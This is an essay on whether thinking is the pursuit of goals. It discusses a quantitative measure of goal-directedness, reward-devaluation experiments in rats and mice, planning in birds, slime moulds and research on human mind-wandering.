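Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes towards it 90 per cent of the time. The best model gives a probability of 0.9 to a turn towards the cheese and 0.1 to a turn away. The logarithms of these are −0.152 and −3.322, so the average is 0.9 × (−0.152) + 0.1 × (−3.322) = −0.469. Random choice gives every turn a probability of one half, and the logarithm of that is −1. The mouse therefore scores −0.469 − (−1), or about 0.53 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, and their own example is a mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which scores 0.19 on their scale or 0.28 bits.)

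The score is also the number of bits saved per turn in Yudkowsky's test. If we know that the mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time, we can describe a hundred of its turns in about 47 bits instead of 100. We can also read the score as evidence. If a mouse turns towards the cheese nine times out of ten, that result is about 40 times as likely from a mouse that follows the cheese 90 per cent of the time as from one that turns at random.

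The stone scores 0 because it only ever has one option, so there is nothing to predict. A mouse that always turns left also scores 0, because it gets the cheese only half the time. A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese scores 1, because always missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than always getting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that this score could be given a minus sign.

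They avoid the triviality objection by measuring goals over something other than the system's own actions. Any system that behaves without randomness gets the top score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so they say it wouldn't be very insightful to ask how strongly a language model aims to produce the text it produces, and that it would be better to ask whether its text makes a program's tests pass. They also prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect.

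Despite its name, the measure concerns outcome-directedness, since it ignores what goes on inside the system. It also depends on the situations in which someone observes the system. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always turns left scores a perfect 1. To find out whether the cheese affects which way the mouse turns, an observer has to move the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score can change with the surroundings, and suggest that interventions might help distinguish true goals from false ones. They describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a goal, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show that there is no goal.

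### Missing cheese, too many cheeses and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use the same mouse to argue that no such measure can be objective. In their first case, the maze contains no cheese. Since no path leads to cheese, every path is equally good, and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random.

This criticism of the score fails. Rajcic and Søgaard concede in a footnote that every mouse in the empty maze scores 0. They answer that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. But if the score measures evidence, a 0 means only that watching a mouse in this maze can't tell us whether it wants cheese. The case does show that having a goal isn't the same as getting a high score, since a woman can still be looking for her keys after a thief has taken them.

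A related complaint is that the score doesn't separate wanting something from being able to get it. A mouse with a blocked nose may want the cheese and still do no better than chance. Other researchers, including some who test language models, have tried to correct for this by first estimating what a system can do.

The second case concerns how finely to describe a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat? Would it settle for the cheese tomorrow? An experimenter can answer some of these questions, for example by offering bread instead, but there will always be a finer distinction that nobody has tested.

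An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows that it can be hard to tell from a system's behaviour which goal it has. They put agents in a small grid and gave them a goal region of one to four squares. Scored on the goal they had been given, agents got 37.8 for a single square and between 16.8 and 21.4 for larger regions, since a bigger target is easier to hit by luck. When a program instead looked for whichever goal best fitted each agent's behaviour, the score stayed above 32. The agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one they had been given predicted their movements better. Nobody could tell from these runs whether an agent would have gone to the farther squares if the nearer ones had disappeared.

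This objection is right up to a point. There may be no fact about whether a mouse wants cheese or only food of a certain smell, just as someone who orders a coffee may not have decided whether decaffeinated would do. But there can still be a fact about whether the mouse wants cheese or wants to avoid it. Similarly, the length of a coastline depends on the ruler, because a shorter ruler follows more of the inlets, but Norway has more coast than Belgium whichever ruler we use.

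In the third case, two mice can smell the same cheese and watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's choice depends on the other's, so the diagram of causes contains a loop and the usual calculation no longer works. Rajcic and Søgaard say that methods designed for such cases soon become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

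This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to score AI agents that work together or compete, but it gives us little reason to doubt that the mice have goals. If we divide time into short steps, the loop disappears because each mouse responds to what the other did a moment earlier. The calculation may still be enormous, but there will be a fact about tomorrow's weather even though that is also extremely hard to calculate.

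Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful that looking inside a system can reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained other programs to identify the task from a network's weights. The programs did no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in a network, because very different weights can serve the same goal. But the weights determine how a network sorts, so running it on a few examples should reveal which task it had learned. The weights therefore contained the information, even though these programs failed to extract it. Their better argument is that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for anything yellow, and nothing in its head would then distinguish cheese from a lemon.

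They accept measuring goals as a practical tool if researchers are open about their assumptions, but would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations.

### Whether an agent's goals have to fit together

Judging a system by its behaviour and judging it by its internal states can lead to different conclusions about whether it has a goal. An AI agent that runs an online shop might have internal states representing two goals, high profits and satisfied customers. On Monday it might refund everyone who complains, on Tuesday charge them a fee to recover the money, and on Wednesday apologise and refund the fee. Someone who saw only this behaviour would find no outcome that the agent reliably brought about, and so no reason to credit it with either goal, while someone who could read its internal states would find both.

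If each internal state gets its content separately, nothing guarantees that the contents will fit together, so Shea wants accounts based on internal states to add coherence as a condition of agency. He thinks such accounts rarely make this condition explicit. More sophisticated systems have a greater need for coherence, because more elaborate ways of choosing actions create more opportunities for one action to undo what another has achieved. Engineers will have to build or train this consistency into their agents.

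Shea uses "coherence" loosely, and he says that substantial incoherence is normal in people. A stricter version would face the triviality objection again. Yudkowsky says that a process with circular preferences isn't optimising as it cycles through them. One of his readers replied that if a jailer offers you food, water or a good book every few hours, you won't pick the same thing each time. Your choices seem circular until we describe the options as food when hungry and water when thirsty. But if we may redescribe options as finely as we like, we can make any set of choices look consistent, and even the shopkeeping agent would meet the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Coherence is informative only if we decide beforehand which differences between outcomes count.

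### What the optimisation view has to add

The optimisation view doesn't need a complete theory of what goals are. But whenever its defenders credit something with a goal, they need to name an outcome other than the behaviour itself. They then have to predict what the system will do when someone blocks its usual route or moves the target, and do so better than anyone could without mentioning goals. The mouse that follows the cheese passes this test. The stone fails it, even if its goal is only to lie still, because we can predict its behaviour just as well from friction. Whether the mouse turns right when the cheese moves to the right doesn't depend on which outcomes people choose to ask about.

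This gives the sufficiency claim some content, since a system can now fail to count as pursuing goals efficiently. It also makes the necessity claim much riskier. If the person at the sink remembered a schoolfriend's laugh in order to feel less lonely, such memories should come less often when there is company in the kitchen. If no goal predicts the course of the daydream better than the fact that one thing reminded the dreamer of another, then calling the daydream the pursuit of a goal adds as little as it does for the stone.

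## What experiments on animals show about acting for a goal

A mouse that reliably goes to the cheese wherever an experimenter puts it may not be going there *because* it expects cheese. To find out, psychologists keep the route the same and change how much the animal values the food.

### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that didn't depend on pressing. They then made some of the rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and the others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed it less than the others did.

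No food arrived during this test, so the rats couldn't learn from it that pressing now led to something disgusting. They had learned on separate occasions that the lever produced this food and that this food made them sick, and they had to combine the two. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. Adams and Dickinson also checked that the two aversions were about equally strong.

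An older theory held that a reward merely strengthens the tendency to repeat whatever the animal did just before it. If that were true, both groups should have pressed equally often, since no rat had ever pressed the lever and then felt sick.

The theory fits the results better when animals have trained for longer. In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed the lever less once the food was spoiled, but rats that had earned 500 did not. The rats with more training kept working for food that they would refuse to eat.

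*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that whether a rat forms a habit depends on more than the number of rewards it earns. About 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit in a rat that is free to press throughout a long session. Bouton's laboratory trained other rats to press only during a 30-second tone, and after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses they still stopped when the food lost its value. These rats had earned food in only about half of the tones. When rats could earn food in every tone, they did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to their actions once the reward becomes predictable. This can't be the full explanation, because when the signal was a lever sliding into the cage, rats formed a habit whether the reward was predictable or not.

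Habits can also be undone. Moving a rat to a different cage or giving it unexpected food can make its lever pressing depend on the food's value again. Bouton concludes that a habit suppresses the rat's knowledge of what the lever is for without erasing it.

### A belief and a desire

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this method into a general standard in 1990. According to their restatement in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), we should explain an animal's action by its thoughts only if experiments show that the action depends on a belief that the action causes some outcome and on a desire for that outcome. The action should therefore change when the outcome loses its value and when the action no longer causes it.

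A pigeon can look purposeful and still fail the second test. If a small light always comes on before food arrives, the pigeon soon pecks at the light, as if to get the food. Heyes and Dickinson describe a version in which pecking cancels the food. The pigeon pecks and gets nothing, so the light stops being a signal for food and the pecking dies away. Food then follows the light again, and the pigeon goes back to pecking. One bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. It resumed pecking after getting food by *not* pecking, which makes no sense if it pecked because it believed that pecking produced food.

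The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can settle what an animal believes, and that these tests take too little account of how the animal evolved and lives. Heyes and Dickinson accept the first point and give an example of how a test could mislead. Rats that learned to work for sugar water when hungry don't work harder for it when thirsty unless they have already drunk it while thirsty. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes a similar result with food. Rats trained when hungry work just as hard when they are no longer hungry, until they have eaten the food in that state. A rat can therefore fail the test because it hasn't found out what the food is worth to it now.

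They answer the second point by arguing that evolution makes an animal's behaviour look rational in its normal surroundings, whether or not the animal is reasoning. To find out if it is, an experimenter has to create a situation that evolution didn't prepare it for.

### Two ways to value a lever

Two simple learning programs show what the devaluation test can detect. Suppose pressing a lever produces food half the time, and the food is worth 1 point. After enough practice, both programs calculate the value of a press as 0.5, but they do so in different ways.

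The first program is *model-based*. It stores the chance that a press produces food separately from the value of the food, and multiplies the two each time it decides whether to press. The second program is *model-free*. It stores only the average value of its past presses, with no record of what made them valuable.

Now the food becomes worthless. The model-based program calculates 0.5 × 0 = 0 and stops pressing at once. The model-free program still has 0.5 in its memory, so it carries on. It can correct the number only by pressing again and applying a rule such as

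new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

Each worthless press removes a tenth of the stored value, so the value falls from 0.5 to 0.45, then to 0.405, and drops below 0.05 only on the twenty-second press.

During a test without food, the stored value would fall in this way even if the food were still good, so experimenters compare two groups of animals rather than only watching whether one group slows down. Model-free learners would slow down equally in both groups, while model-based learners in the two groups would treat the lever differently, starting with the first press.

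The model-free method needs very little memory or calculation, and it works well if nothing changes. A model-based program facing a long series of choices might have to work through thousands of possible futures. However, the model-free method can't explain the rats' behaviour by itself, because a model-free program would fail the test whether it had made ten presses or 500. Many psychologists therefore think that animals have both systems, and that control passes from one to the other with practice.

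A model-free program could also pass the test without representing food at all. It could store one value for pressing when hungry and another for pressing when full, and so stop pressing after a large meal. Making the food aversive after training avoids this problem, because the program never pressed for aversive food during training.

### Switching a habit off

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) ran both of Heyes and Dickinson's tests on mice whose heads were held still. Holding the head still will let researchers watch the same brain cells while a habit forms. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, when a drink became available every 30 seconds on average, one group practised for two days and the other for seven.

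Manusky and colleagues reduced the value of the drink by letting each mouse have as much as it wanted for 45 minutes, then gave the mouse ten minutes with the lever and no drinks. On another day they did the same with the flavour the mouse hadn't worked for, to check whether fullness alone made it press less. Mice with two days of practice pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. Mice with seven days of practice pressed about equally often on both days.

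In the second test, a drink arrived every 20 seconds if the mouse did nothing, and each press restarted the 20-second wait. The mice with less practice soon pressed less. The others kept pressing and got fewer drinks.

Manusky and colleagues then used a drug to quiet the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier research had linked to habits. They gave the drug only after training, before the tests. Mice with seven days of practice now passed both tests. The lever produced nothing during the first test, so the mice could hardly have learned then that it produced chocolate. They must have known this all along, which supports Bouton's view that habits suppress knowledge without erasing it.

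An animal can also act out of habit and for a goal within the same few seconds. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, mice that had been trained for a long time kept pressing a lever after their reward had lost its value, but they licked less and checked less often whether the reward had come. We therefore have to ask whether each action, rather than each animal, is directed at a goal.

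### The trouble with people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues seemed to have produced a habit in people in a laboratory. They trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Afterwards, people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while people with three days of training kept pressing.

Other researchers have struggled to repeat this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to the wrist, and some of them had over 16 times as much practice as the others. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. Students with extra practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had protected that wrist.

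Changing what the action achieves gave the same result. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues rewarded people for pressing a key when they saw certain shapes. People practised four times as much with one shape as with another. Then, without warning, the chance of a reward became 60 per cent if they pressed and 90 per cent if they didn't. In the first experiment, with 50 people, the rate of pressing fell from 90 to 38 per cent for the more practised shape and from 88 to 36 per cent for the other. The researchers also found no effect of extra practice in two further experiments.

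Some researchers had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar failures. Most people in their own snack experiments didn't press much less, even after one day of practice, so the researchers suggested that the task was so good at producing habits that further practice made no difference. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is tired of crisps right now may press keys to earn a few more packets for tomorrow, or because there is nothing else to do, rather than out of habit.

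To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds, each of which earned money. After training, a message announced that gold would now cost money. Of 107 people, 71 clearly changed their behaviour, and most of the other 36 changed it somewhat. People with more practice adapted better. In the group that practised for three days, 77 per cent clearly changed their behaviour, compared with 56 per cent of the group that practised for one day. Those who kept pressing for gold also tended to say that they disliked it less, and the researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed data from two of the snack experiments.

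These correlations are modest, between 0.2 and 0.32, so a weak loss of value probably explains only part of the apparent habits. It may also be easier to follow a clear warning about money than to act on a slight distaste for crisps. But the basic criticism is sound, because researchers usually infer a habit when an action doesn't change, and that can happen for many reasons. *Hierarchical Action Control* also warns that it isn't straightforward to show that an action is a habit.

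Time pressure has worked better for revealing habits in people. Molinero and colleagues describe an experiment in which people practised one set of responses for a long time and then had to learn a partly conflicting set. They often made the old response when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. This suggests that they had formed habits but could usually override them with enough time.

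### Food for tomorrow

A rat pressing a lever acts to get food it expects within seconds. Planning for tomorrow requires more, because the animal has to prepare for a situation it isn't in yet and perhaps for a need it doesn't yet feel.

In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton, Anthony Dickinson and a colleague tested whether western scrub jays, which store food in the wild, plan for the future. Each jay spent some mornings in a room where it got breakfast and others in a room where it got none. One evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave the birds nuts that they could store in either room. The jays put about three times as many in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, one room served peanuts for breakfast and the other served dog food. When the jays had both foods to store, they tended to put each one in the room that didn't serve it.

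A preference for places where something good had happened doesn't easily explain these results, since it would have led the jays to store the nuts in the wrong room. But they might have an inborn tendency to spread their supplies, storing each food where they haven't found it before. A jay following that rule would store the food in the same places without thinking about the next morning.

According to Spokane Public Radio's *ravens surprise scientists by showing they can plan* (2017), doubts of this kind led Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath to test five ravens on tasks that ravens don't do in the wild. They taught the birds to use a stone to get food out of a puzzle box. The next day, with the box out of sight, they offered the stone alongside objects that were useless as tools. They returned the box 15 minutes later. Scientific American reports that the ravens chose the stone nearly 80 per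 cent of the time and used it successfully 86 per cent of the times they chose it.

The ravens also learned to exchange a token for food, and National Geographic's *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017) reports that they succeeded at this more than 90 per cent of the time. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) report in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* that the birds still succeeded after delays of up to 17 hours, and conclude that planning evolved separately in the crow family and in apes.

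Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a much simpler process could produce such results. When something repeatedly comes before food, an animal can start to find it rewarding in itself, as a child may come to love the tune of an ice-cream van. The ravens had used the stone to get food many times before the test, so they may have picked it because they liked it, without needing to think about the absent box. When the box reappeared, seeing it would have prompted them to use the stone as they had in training.

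Lind simulated the raven experiment and an earlier one on great apes with a program that learned only in this way. The program did about as well as the animals and reproduced the difference between the ravens' results and the apes'. The stone and the token had become valuable to the program before the first test.

The ravens' self-control, which Kabadayi and Osvath also took as evidence of planning, may have a similar explanation. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* describes a simulated animal that can take a small reward now or wait for a better one. At first it waits only by chance. The better reward follows the situation that waiting leads to, so that situation becomes rewarding too, and the animal learns to wait. *Great apes can defer exchange* reports that chimpanzees and orangutans can keep an object and trade it for food after a long delay, but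 acknowledges that they may choose the object only because of the many past rewards it has earned them.

Lind's simulation shows that a high score isn't enough to establish that a raven has planned, but it doesn't prove that ravens learn this way, since two different processes can lead to the same score. Spoiling the reward would be more informative. Suppose a raven learned, with no stone in sight, that the box now contained something disgusting. The next time it was offered the stone, it should leave it alone if it had been choosing it in order to open the box, but still take it if it simply liked the stone.

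### Pausing at a fork

In the 1930s, psychologists noticed that a rat in a maze sometimes stops at a junction and looks down one path and then the other before choosing. Edward Tolman thought the rat might be trying out the choices in its head, but nobody could check this just by watching rats.

In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from many hippocampal cells that track a rat's position, while rats paused at a junction. Cells that normally fired farther along the paths became active in order, first for one path and then for the other, as if the rat were running ahead. In 2009 Redish and Matthijs van der Meer reported that some cells that respond when a rat gets food also fire at the point of decision. The rat's brain therefore seems to represent both where a path leads and what is at the end of it.

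This is closer to what people mean by thinking than anything a rat does at a lever. It resembles the problem solver's loop of proposing and testing plans. The timing also fits, since rats pause most while learning a maze or after the food has moved, and less as the route becomes a habit.

But a rat's brain could represent two paths without comparing them. In 2020 Kenneth Kay and his colleagues found that as rats ran towards a fork, activity in the hippocampus could switch between the two paths about eight times a second, even when the rats didn't stop. Some of the switching may therefore be a regular rhythm that continues whether or not the rat is deciding. To show that the rat uses these signals to choose, researchers would have to change what the cells represent and see whether the rat goes a different way.

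### Slime moulds and digger wasps

In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and his colleagues let *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould that is a single enormous cell with no neurons, spread through a small maze. They put food at two points, with four possible routes between them. Within hours, the mould had withdrawn from the dead ends and the longer routes, leaving one thick tube that joined the two points by roughly the shortest path.

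The mould did this without comparing the routes. Fluid pulses through its tubes, which widen when a lot flows through them and shrink when little does. A shorter route lets more fluid through, so its tubes widen and let through still more. This explains the result without supposing that anything inside the mould represents the maze or food it hasn't touched.

Slime moulds can also seem to anticipate events. In another experiment, researchers exposed them to cold, dry air three times at regular intervals, and the moulds slowed down each time. Many slowed down again when a fourth spell was due, although the air hadn't changed. In *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms*, Severs and Wang (2025) argue that such behaviour can count as making decisions even if it involves no representations. They recognise the danger that almost any useful response might then count as a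 decision.

Others would apply such words to fewer cases. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, prefers the term "coordination", because if every kind of regulation in a living thing counts as cognition, the word no longer distinguishes anything. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, proposes a test for plants that we could also apply to slime moulds. The organism must combine several signals, select flexibly among possible responses, use information that outlasts the immediate stimulus, and adjust as a whole in a way that no simple link between stimulus and response could describe. Rosciglione thinks passing this test is enough for minimal cognition, but not for intelligence in the sense of deliberate problem solving. Levin and Resnik, who treat intelligence as a matter of degree, would apply the word more widely.

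The female digger wasp is the traditional example of an animal that only seems to think. She brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. In the nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away while a wasp was in her burrow. She brought it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. Fabre did this 40 times, and she never took the cricket straight in. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of mindless routine.

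In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story back to its sources and found that people who retold it had left out some of Fabre's results. When Fabre tried the same trick on wasps from another colony, they stopped inspecting after two or three times and dragged the cricket straight in. Later observers also got mixed results. The wasps may still have been following a fairly simple rule, but the evidence never showed that they would repeat themselves forever. People who tell the story to contrast insects with humans are also relying on a test that humans sometimes fail, as when someone who has checked twice that the stove is off goes back to check again.

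### Where thinking comes in

The most convincing evidence of thinking in these experiments comes from the rats that stopped working for spoiled food. They used what they knew about the lever and the food in a situation they had never met. This reasoning is so simple that a program can do it with one multiplication. But it concerns food that isn't present, and the rat could be wrong about that food, so anyone who holds that thinking is representing has good reason to count it as thought. Someone who holds that thought requires consciousness would also need to know whether the rat experiences anything.

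The slime mould found a short path through a maze, which is harder than pressing a lever, but there is less reason to say that it thought. We can infer little about how another creature solves a problem from how difficult we find it. The jays and ravens may well have been planning, but we would also expect the published scores from simpler processes.

The mice with a habit are like the driver who thinks less about a familiar route. Their habit worked well until Manusky and colleagues changed the rules, and then they got fewer drinks than the other mice. This supports the idea that an agent has to represent outcomes to succeed in many circumstances, although it can still succeed without thought when circumstances are stable.

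These experiments don't show whether *all* thinking serves a goal. Experimenters usually make an animal hungry or thirsty before they test it, so that it has a goal they can measure. If rats ever think without a goal, for example by wondering about the next room, the experimenters would probably see only a delay in pressing the lever.

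## Whether human thought always serves a goal

The necessity claim, that all thinking is the pursuit of some goal, is easier to test on people than on rats because people can report what they are thinking. Psychologists test it by interrupting people at random moments and asking what they were just thinking about.

### How often minds wander

The best-known example is Killingsworth and Gilbert's *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (2010). An iPhone app contacted 2,250 adults at random times of day and asked how they felt, what they were doing, and whether they were thinking about something else. They answered yes to the last question in 46.9 per cent of the samples, and in at least 30 per cent of those taken during each activity except making love.

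Many writers have since repeated that people spend almost half their waking lives mind-wandering. Seli, Beaty and colleagues (2018), in *How pervasive is mind wandering, really?*, showed how much the figure depends on the question. They contacted students by phone ten times a day for a week. Half the students got a yes-or-no question and said their minds had wandered 40 per cent of the time. The other half chose from five answers, ranging from complete focus on what they were doing to complete focus on something else. They reported complete focus on something else only 12 per cent of the time, but at least slight distraction 60 per cent of the time. According to the psychologist Yana Weinstein, 145 studies had used at least 69 versions of the question and its answers.

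Even a perfect question of this kind wouldn't measure aimless thought. A man who plans his daughter's birthday party while driving to work is thinking about something other than driving, but he has a clear goal. Someone who sits on a beach thinking idly about the waves would say her mind hadn't wandered.

### Thought with nothing to pull it back

Irving and Thompson, in *The Philosophy of Mind-Wandering*, compare two commuters. A programmer thinks about the chicken she will cook for dinner, then a line of code, then a joke she heard. A teacher keeps thinking about a difficult pupil. Neither is thinking about the journey, but only the programmer's mind is wandering.

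For Irving and Thompson, the difference is whether a distracted person would feel pulled back to the topic. If so, the thinking is *guided*. When rustling papers distract a mathematician working on a proof in a library, she is annoyed and returns to the proof. The teacher would feel pulled back to her pupil, even if she would rather forget him, but the programmer would feel no pull back to the chicken. Irving and Thompson therefore define mind-wandering as unguided thinking.

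This is close to Flint's test for optimisation, which is whether a system gets back on course after a disturbance. If Irving and Thompson are right, a wandering train of thought has no course to get back to. It would then be a counterexample to the necessity claim, if it counts as thinking.

But goals do affect where minds wander. In an experiment that Irving and Thompson describe, researchers told people they would have to name American states after a concentration task. During the task, about 70 per cent of their wandering thoughts were about geography, compared with less than 10 per cent for people who weren't expecting the quiz. Irving calls this the "Puzzle of the Purposeful Wanderer" in *Mind-wandering is unguided attention* (2016). His solution is that a goal can bring a topic to mind without keeping it there.

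This is a good solution, but the experiment also supports the optimisation view. Knowing someone's goal let the researchers predict her stray thoughts much better than they could have without it, and a real goal should make such predictions possible. It is less clear how much mind-wandering this applies to. Irving and Thompson cite another study in which at least a quarter of people's wandering thoughts were about a specific goal, so many of the others may not have been.

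*Attention and Voluntariness in the Wandering Mind* objects to Irving's definition with the case of a woman reading a novel she loves. A description of a meal reminds her of a holiday, and soon she is imagining life as a celebrity chef. She keeps feeling pulled back to the book but can't resist the fantasy. Her mind is wandering, even though Irving's definition implies that it can't be while she feels that pull. The paper proposes instead that mind-wandering is "voluntarily passive" attention, in which a person lets other forces direct her thoughts.

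People sometimes let their minds wander on purpose. According to the same paper, up to 40 per cent of reports of mind-wandering in laboratory studies describe it as intentional. In an experiment reported in PsyBlog's *Mind Wandering And Zoning Out Is Not All Bad, Psychologists Argue* (2016), an easy task produced more intentional wandering and a difficult task more unintentional wandering. Welhaf, Bugg and Banks (2025), in *Who can strategically modulate mind wandering?*, discuss evidence that people choose convenient moments for it. In *Mind Wandering in Chinese Daily Lives*, people had noticed their minds wandering in 60 per cent of the samples, and in more than half of those they were willing to let it continue.

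A defender of the necessity claim can say that these people have a goal, such as relieving boredom. That would explain why the programmer daydreams on the train, but not why her thoughts move from the code to the joke. Similarly, people may go to bed to be fresh for an exam, but their dreams needn't serve that goal.

### Thoughts that arrive by themselves

Yudkowsky and Soares count choosing which thoughts to think as a form of steering. Galen Strawson thinks people choose their thoughts far less often than they suppose. In *Mental ballistics* (2003), he argues that most thoughts happen to us. *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, by the philosopher George Seli (2017), quotes one of his examples, in which Strawson wants some coffee and finds himself wondering where the filter papers are, without having decided to wonder about them.

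Strawson says the same about deliberate thinking. When you decide what to cook tonight, you can ask yourself the question, concentrate on it and bring your attention back when it strays, but then you have to wait for an idea such as "pasta" to come to mind. You can't choose to think of pasta, because you would already have to have thought of it to make that choice. On this account, people prepare for thoughts and prompt them, but the thoughts themselves aren't actions. The Brains Blog's *Mental actions* makes a similar point about simple choices between two keys. Signals in favour of each key build up in the brain until one set crosses a threshold, and that crossing isn't something the person does.

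George Seli replies that Strawson sets too strict a standard. Strawson seems to require that we control a thought directly, without doing anything else to bring it about, and even the acts of concentration he accepts would not meet that standard. Seli also doubts that Strawson's sense of passivity is independent evidence, because people's beliefs can affect how much control they feel. In one experiment, people who had read essays arguing against free will showed less of an effect that psychologists use to measure the feeling of being in control.

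The dispute matters less to the necessity claim than it might seem, because a thought can serve a goal without being an action. A fisherman's catch serves his goal although he can't make the fish bite, and "pasta" answers the question about dinner however the thought arrived. Strawson's account even helps Yudkowsky and Soares with the regress their argument faces, because it says most thoughts don't need to be chosen. However, it gives them only occasional steering. The thought about the filter papers served Strawson's wish for coffee, but thoughts can also arrive when nobody has asked a question or wanted anything.

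### Rodin's Thinker and Aristotle's contemplation

In a lecture published in 1968, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle asked what Rodin's statue *The Thinker* is doing. Perhaps some words are running through the man's head. But the same words could run through the head of someone only reciting them from memory, so a list of the words wouldn't tell us whether the man was thinking. Ryle compared this with two boys who each close one eye, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A photograph would show no difference, but only the wink is meant to achieve something and can fail.

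Ryle answered that the Thinker is trying things out, saying things to himself to see whether they lead anywhere, like an explorer who follows a track without knowing where it goes. This supports the necessity claim, because the man's purpose is what makes his muttering count as thinking. But Ryle's example is a man pondering a problem he hasn't solved, and Aristotle was more interested in what people do after they have solved one.

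In the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that contemplation seems to be the only activity people love for its own sake, because nothing comes of it except the contemplating. He adds that people who already know something spend their time more pleasantly than those still inquiring. Elsewhere he contrasts activities such as building a house, which are incomplete until they reach their end, with activities such as seeing, which are complete at every moment.

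A woman on a park bench might go through Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number because she thinks it is beautiful. She has understood it for years and isn't preparing to teach it. We can test whether her goal is pleasure by offering to replace the proof with something she enjoys just as much, such as an ice cream, and seeing whether she minds. If we say instead that her goal is to contemplate the proof, we only restate what she is doing, as we would if we said that a stone's goal is to lie still.

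She isn't quite like the stone, though, because if a child's ball rolled under the bench she would throw it back and return to the proof. Her thinking is guided, and she would probably say that it has a point. But the word "efficient" is hard to apply to it. Unlike a builder who finishes the same house in half the time, she would gain nothing by getting through the proof faster. Contemplation may have a goal in some sense without being something one could improve by reaching the end sooner.

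### Whether aimless thought is useful

If wandering thoughts regularly solved people's problems, it would be more plausible that they serve a hidden goal. *Inspired by Distraction* (Baird, Smallwood and colleagues, 2012) seemed to show that they do solve problems. In the study, 145 people listed unusual uses for everyday objects, with two minutes for each object. Some then spent 12 minutes on an easy task with digits, some on a harder task that required memory, and some sitting quietly. The rest had no break. Afterwards everyone listed uses for the same objects and for some new ones.

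People who had done the easy task improved more than everyone else, but only on the objects they had already seen. They also reported slightly more mind-wandering than those with the harder task, averaging 2.47 against 2.15 on a five-point scale, although they hadn't thought about the objects any more often. Baird and colleagues concluded that letting the mind wander may help to solve problems. But this doesn't easily explain why people who sat quietly, who were also free to let their minds wander, improved no more than people who had no break.

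Other researchers have tried and failed to confirm the effect. Murray, Liang and colleagues, in *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, ran two studies with 443 people in total. They asked people during the task whether their minds were wandering, instead of only once at the end, when people may have forgotten. They found no evidence that mind-wandering made people more creative, and they report that two other teams also found no connection. Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, tested 85 people and found no effect on listing unusual uses. Mind-wandering did help with easy word puzzles that people had seen before, but only when they knew their minds were wandering.

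Irving and his colleagues suspect that laboratory tasks are too dull. According to the University of Virginia, they asked people for new uses for a brick or a paperclip, then showed them a three-minute video of either two men folding laundry or a scene from *When Harry Met Sally*. ScienceAlert reports that mind-wandering helped people find new ideas only if they had watched the more interesting video. This may explain why the results conflict, but it also means the benefit, if real, depends on the circumstances.

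Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019), in *When the Muses Strike*, studied creative ideas in daily life rather than in laboratory tasks. Each evening for one or two weeks, 185 physicists and professional writers described their most important creative idea of the day and what they had been doing when it came to them. About a fifth of the ideas had come while they were neither working nor thinking about the problem. The participants rated these ideas as no better or worse than the others.

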